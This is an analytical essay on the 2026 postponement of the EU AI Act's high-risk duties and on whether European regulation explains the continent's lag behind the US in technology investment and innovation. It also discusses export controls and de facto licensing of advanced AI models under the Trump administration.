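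The Commission refused the next day, saying there would be no pause and no grace period. In September, Draghi asked for a narrower pause in the same speech in which he criticised the GDPR's effect on the cost of data. It would cover only the high-risk duties and last until the EU better understood their drawbacks. In October, the Commission announced a €1 billion plan to promote AI that left the law's requirements alone, as Jones reported. But on 19 November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the high-risk duties.

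The official reason for the postponement was that the EU was not ready. The law states many high-risk duties in general terms, for example that a system must be appropriately accurate. Technical standards turn these duties into specific tests and procedures, and companies that follow the standards are presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies had not finished their work, and some governments had not yet set up the authorities that would supervise companies. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), starting on time would have risked a significant increase in costs.

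This reasoning supports the complaint that uncertainty makes rules expensive to follow. It does not justify repealing the duties once the standards exist, and the preamble states that the changes do not lower the level of protection.

The Commission first proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Fixed dates let companies plan, but if the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in 2027.

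The two institutions had hoped to agree in April 2026, but a dispute over regulated products delayed them, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Parliament wanted AI in all such products to be regulated through each product's own laws instead of directly by the AI Act. On 7 May they compromised and agreed to do this only for machinery. Parliament approved the compromise on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

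### What the postponement changed

The duties for systems in listed fields now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Both delays are shorter than the two years the chief executives requested.

For some systems, the delay will be much longer in practice. A system already on the market when the duties start has to meet them only if its maker later makes significant changes to its design, according to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, though it must comply by August 2030 if public authorities use it. This rule was in the original law, but the postponement gives companies another 16 months to qualify for it. The rule also gives them a reason to leave old designs unchanged,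 which is an odd result for a law meant to help innovation.

Other changes reduce the burden directly. Companies with fewer than 750 employees may now qualify for some of the relief that the law had reserved for smaller ones, including simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. AI that only improves a product's convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, so fewer products will be classified as high-risk. The Commission also wanted to abolish companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, but Parliament kept a weaker version.

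The regulation also made the AI Act stricter in places. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and their makers have not taken adequate precautions. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained more power over products built on those models when the same company makes both.

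The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, although the chief executives had asked it to. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the regulation as a broad pause. Developers such as Mistral still have to meet these duties, which limits how much the postponement can help Europe catch up in AI models. The postponement mainly benefits companies that build or use AI for particular tasks, and many of those in Europe rely on American models.

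### Objections and the GDPR proposal

More than a hundred civil society organisations, including the network European Digital Rights, opposed the Commission's wider simplification plans in November 2025, arguing that it was dismantling fundamental rights protections. Delaying part of the AI Act means that people assessed by high-risk systems, such as job applicants, must wait longer for safeguards like human oversight, though the GDPR and anti-discrimination laws still protect them.

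The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* criticizes the procedure as well. The Commission used a fast-track process without a full public consultation or impact assessment, and it changed central provisions only months before they were to apply. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money early, while those that had waited gained time, so companies may learn to wait. Jan Eeckhout, an economist in the Kent Clark Center's poll, warned in 2024 that delayed or haphazard regulation would be worse for the industry than the AI Act.

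Another objection concerns sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity, which the regulation lets more companies process to find and correct bias in their AI systems. The Regulatory Review reported fears that the proposal's safeguards were too weak and that dominant companies, which hold the most data, would gain most. The final text partly addresses these fears by letting companies use such data only when "strictly necessary", rather than "necessary" as the Commission had proposed, and by requiring them to delete it once they have corrected the bias.

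On the same day as the AI proposal, the Commission proposed a separate Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR, and negotiators were still working on it in mid-2026. Its most important provision for AI would have confirmed that developers may rely on *legitimate interest* to train models on personal data. This legal ground requires no consent, but the developer's interest must outweigh the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses. The member states' governments removed the provision from their compromise text, according to CCIA.

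The EU has therefore loosened the AI Act before the GDPR, even though researchers have measured costs from the GDPR and have not yet measured any from the AI Act. Postponing duties that had not yet started was probably easier than taking away rights that Europeans already use. With the GDPR unchanged, developers can still rely on legitimate interest to use personal data, but they must justify it case by case to data protection authorities, whose objections have delayed the release of several American models in Europe.

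## What else explains the gap, and does exporting European rules help European firms?

The regulatory costs that economists have measured are too small to explain most of Europe's lag in venture capital, so most of it must have other causes. Bradford (2024) gives the best-known account of them in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, arguing that the gap is older than the rules critics blame for it. Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, but the EU hardly regulated the digital economy until 2010, when the Commission opened its first antitrust investigation of Google. Before then, its only notable digital laws were a 1995 data protection law that was weaker than the GDPR and a 2000 law that protected online platforms from liability for what their users posted, much as American law does. Even so, Europe produced no equivalent of Google or Facebook.

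American founders had somewhat more freedom even then. The United States had no general privacy law, and its immunity for platforms was broader than Europe's and four years older. Some legal scholars trace Silicon Valley's success partly to these differences. One of them, Tal Zarsky, wrote in a review of Bradford's article for the online journal Jotwell that her point about the years before 2010 "can be countered". But the legal differences were much smaller than they are today, and the gap in technology firms opened anyway.

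### Bradford's explanation

Bradford's first explanation is the fragmented European market. The EU has 24 official languages and 27 sets of tax and consumer rules. Amazon could begin by selling English-language books across the whole United States, while a Danish start-up soon runs out of potential customers at home. In 2015, only 4% of the digital services consumed in the EU were cross-border sales.

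Europe's capital markets are also shallow. Start-ups there have relied more on banks, which avoid risk. In the United States, a change to pension rules in the late 1970s let pension funds invest in young companies, which by some estimates increased the money entrusted to venture capital funds tenfold within a few years. Most European pension funds still face restrictions on such investments. The American government also paid for much of the early research, including the network that preceded the internet.

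Another cause is bankruptcy law. In much of Europe, entrepreneurs who fail stay liable for their debts for longer than in the US and keep fewer of their possessions, which discourages people from starting risky companies. Europe also attracts less foreign talent than the US, where 55% of start-ups worth over $1 billion have an immigrant founder. Bradford adds labour law as a fifth cause in a shorter version of her argument. European companies find it harder to dismiss staff, so they are more cautious about hiring and pay. California, by contrast, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so knowledge spreads quickly between firms.

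The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. On bankruptcy, Bradford cites an OECD comparison that places Sweden among the countries where failure costs entrepreneurs most, yet Sweden produced Spotify and Klarna. She also cites a study of a Finnish bankruptcy reform that found no effect on entrepreneurship. She acknowledges that each cause's contribution is hard to measure.

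Several of these causes are themselves laws, which govern how pension funds may invest, how long a bankrupt founder owes money, when a company may dismiss an engineer and who gets a visa. Bradford and her opponents therefore disagree partly because they mean different laws by "regulation". Someone who says that "Europe regulates too much" could accept most of her list of causes. The difference matters for reform, because repealing the GDPR would leave all of these laws in place.

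The venture capital studies suggest that digital rules have widened the gap, even though it predates them. Bradford also points out that American technology giants kept innovating despite EU fines and obligations. But their experience is weak evidence of how the rules affect small European firms, which, as she accepts, bear a heavier burden in proportion to their size.

### How much of the gap does regulation explain?

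Tomić and Dragičević tried to put a number on each cause. They studied the gap in total research spending, public and private, as a share of GDP. Their method, a *decomposition*, has two steps. The first uses data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how research spending varies with each factor, such as venture capital or the strictness of regulation. The second multiplies that estimate by the difference between the United States and the EU in the same factor:

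share of gap = (effect of factor × US–EU difference in factor) ÷ total gap

Suppose countries that score one point higher on some factor spend 0.1% of GDP more on research, and the United States scores three points higher than the EU. The factor then accounts for a research spending gap of 0.3% of GDP. If the full gap is 1% of GDP, the factor explains 30% of it.

By this method, fragmented capital markets explain 51% of the gap, the mix of industries 48% and public research money 34%. Venture capital explains 12% and the size of the integrated market 8%. Regulation explains only 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0% to 9.7%, so the true figure could easily be zero.

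The shares add up to about 155%. Tomić and Dragičević attribute this to factors that move together. For example, a country with fragmented capital markets usually also has less venture capital, so the method can count the same part of the gap twice. In a standard decomposition, the shares and an unexplained remainder must add up to 100%, so a total of 155% would mean that the factors predict a gap about 55% larger than the real one. Either way, the figures are more useful as a rough ranking than as exact shares.

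The low figure for regulation is less informative than it looks, because the study uses the OECD's index of product market regulation, which covers matters such as state ownership, licences and barriers to entry but not the GDPR or the AI Act. Stricter regulation is also associated in the estimate with slightly *more* research spending. Under the standard formula, regulation could therefore add to the American lead only if the index rated the United States as stricter, which is the opposite of what the slogan implies. The association is not statistically significant, but it is another sign that the index misses the rules in dispute.

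Regulation could also affect the gap through the other factors. If the GDPR reduced venture capital, this method would attribute the loss to venture capital rather than regulation. The study is therefore weak evidence that digital rules don't matter, though it is good evidence that Europe's industries, capital markets and public budgets do, which fits both Bradford's and Draghi's accounts.

Most of the widening in the gap between American and European research spending came around the time the GDPR took effect. In Tomić and Dragičević's figures, the gap was 0.82% of GDP in 2005, averaged 0.80% in 2015–17 and 1.22% in 2019–22, and reached 1.40% in 2023. They nevertheless write that it widened steadily, without accelerating when any of the laws arrived. The GDPR need not be to blame, because European spending also rose, from 1.98% to 2.19% of GDP, but American spending rose faster.

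Their figures for digital services are better evidence in the GDPR's favour. European companies' research spending in that sector stayed at 15–18% of the American level from 2010 to 2022, with no visible drop in 2018. If the law had seriously damaged digital research in Europe, this ratio should have fallen.

### What the patents show

The study also counts applications to the European Patent Office in the fields that EU laws affect, which for the GDPR are computer security and cryptography. It includes the European Green Deal, the EU's 2019 climate programme, for comparison. The "filtered" columns cover only patents that Tomić and Dragičević class as high-quality.

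| Field | Years compared | EU growth | US growth | EU, filtered | US, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | 22.6% | 47.4% | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| AI | 2016–20 and 2021 | 97.9% | 78.6% | 126.7% | 104.9% |
| Green technology | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | 20.2% | 3.2% | 20.5% | 8.2% |

European patenting grew in all three fields after these laws, but most critics claim only that Europe grows more slowly than it otherwise would. The unfiltered privacy figures are consistent with that claim.

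The filter reverses the privacy result, but it is a doubtful measure of quality. It keeps patents whose applicants come from more than one country or whose inventors come from at least three, so a team from Paris, Munich and Milan passes but one from Boston, Seattle and San Francisco does not. More collaboration within Europe would therefore look like better European patents. The reversal weakens the case against the GDPR a little, but it doesn't show that the law improved European invention.

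The AI figures are even less informative about the AI Act. They compare the average for 2016–20 with 2021 alone, the year the Act was proposed, and include no data from after the law was adopted. AI patenting was growing quickly everywhere, including by 102.3% outside the EU and the United States. Much of Europe's increase probably came before the proposal.

Tomić and Dragičević suggest that privacy technology did worse because it received no special funding. The EU accompanied its AI and climate laws with large subsidies, including a €43 billion programme for computer chips. This is plausible, but the rules and the money arrived so close together that the study could not separate their effects.

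The study's synthetic control test found no clear effect on AI patents, and its result for privacy patents is also inconclusive. After the GDPR, European privacy patenting was 4.6 percentage points below what the mix of comparison countries predicts, but chance would produce a result like that about a quarter of the time. For green technology, no mix of countries resembled the EU closely enough for a useful comparison.

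Patents are also a poor measure of software. European law does not allow patents on computer programs as such, and AI companies keep secret much of what makes a model good. The number of European AI patents can therefore grow faster than the number of American ones while the EU produces a single notable AI model in a year.

The same records bear on Bradford's point about talent. In 2022, inventors living in the United States contributed the equivalent of 98 AI patents to European applicants, while inventors living in the EU contributed 77 to American ones. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the brain drain runs from the US to Europe. But the records classify inventors by where they live, so a French researcher who moves to California counts as American, and the comparison misses the emigration that worries Draghi and Bradford.

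### Does Europe gain by setting rules for the world?

Some defenders of EU regulation argue that it helps European companies by spreading abroad. Bradford named this spread the *Brussels effect*. EU rules can spread because global companies find one set of practices cheaper than several. Meta, Google, Apple and Microsoft, for example, adopted the GDPR as their worldwide privacy standard. The rules can also spread because other governments copy them. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that, like the AI Act, sorts systems by risk.

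Exporting EU rules might help European firms because their foreign rivals then have to follow them too. If American companies apply EU rules at home as well as in Europe, those rules cannot handicap European firms much, except that compliance costs small companies more relative to their size. The more widely EU rules spread through this "Brussels effect", the less they can explain the transatlantic gap. However, this benefit only removes a disadvantage for European firms and does not put them ahead.

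Any lead for European firms would have to come from complying early. The economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can push companies to develop products that the rest of the world will want later. In Europe, rules helped the mobile phone industry. Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in network equipment in the 1990s, after the EU required a common standard that they had helped to develop.

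Bradford's main digital example is less encouraging for Europe. In 2021 Apple began asking iPhone users whether they wanted apps to track them. The change cost Meta billions of dollars a year, while Apple's own advertising revenue soared. This shows that privacy can be profitable, but Apple is American, and Bradford describes the change as a business strategy as much as a response to EU law.

Meyers and de Streel find the same pattern more widely. Strict rules helped European firms in chemicals and green technology, where they already had an advantage. In digital markets, the EU has often exported its rules without producing globally competitive companies. The green patent figures fit this account, since Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the Green Deal probably strengthened an existing European lead.

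Meyers and de Streel base this conclusion on examples, so they cannot say how often regulation helps. They reject both general deregulation and the belief that regulation automatically produces innovation. They recommend setting ambitious goals while letting companies choose how to meet them, giving companies enough time to adapt, and issuing official guidance that protects those that follow it.

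It is also uncertain whether the Brussels effect will extend to AI. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that countries will converge on European law for new digital technologies. In *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, his 2025 review of three books including one by Bradford, he expects governments to agree only on less important questions, because the rivalry between the United States and China will keep them apart on the rest. Even where their rules look alike, he sees no sign that Europe is leading.

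Training a separate model for Europe is expensive, which encourages developers to build a single model that meets EU rules and use it everywhere. But a company can write the documents that the AI Act requires for a hiring tool and use them only in Europe, or launch the tool there later. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, so other governments cannot yet see how they work in practice.

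### Who bears the cost of the AI Act?

Nagrath, writing for ITIF, argues that the AI Act's costs fall mostly on American firms, which would count against the claim that the Act handicaps Europe. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably passed the Act's computing threshold, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones receive 0.03%. Nagrath worries mainly that the Act will weaken American companies against Chinese competitors that sell little in Europe.

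Nagrath also objects that the Act bases its maximum fines on a company's worldwide turnover. The highest limit, 7%, would be about $20 billion for Microsoft, more than the $13 billion a year that it expected in early 2025 from its entire AI business. But that limit applies only to banned uses, and other violations have lower limits. Basing fines on turnover also makes them large enough to matter to a very large company.

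This argument is hard to reconcile with ITIF's other claim, that regulation helps explain Europe's lag. For both to hold, ITIF would have to show that the AI Act's higher relative cost for small European firms, or later and more expensive access to American models, outweighs the advantage the Act gives European model developers. Nobody has measured these effects for the Act.

### Does the United States still leave AI companies alone?

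The slogan's second half, "the US innovates", became harder to defend in June 2026, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline to comply with the new export controls (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Four days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such measures could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

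An executive order that month had also created an officially voluntary testing programme for the most advanced models. Commentators on the left and right concluded that it was not voluntary in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress made the same criticism in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, after the administration reportedly completed the framework in August without publishing it. In October the legal publication Lawfare also described the result as de facto licensing.

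The American approach may now create more uncertainty for developers of the most advanced models than the EU's does, even though companies often complain about the uncertainty EU rules create. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the American approach as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Anthropic, for example, had to withdraw models that customers were already using. Companies can read the AI Act years before most of its duties apply.

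The two systems still differ greatly. The American measures have affected only a few of the most advanced models, and Anthropic's were offline for less than three weeks. An American start-up that makes hiring software still faces no federal equivalent of the GDPR or the AI Act. Events in 2026 also can't explain a gap that opened decades earlier. But an American rule cut European companies off from Fable 5, which gives them a reason to want a European alternative whatever the EU does with its own laws.
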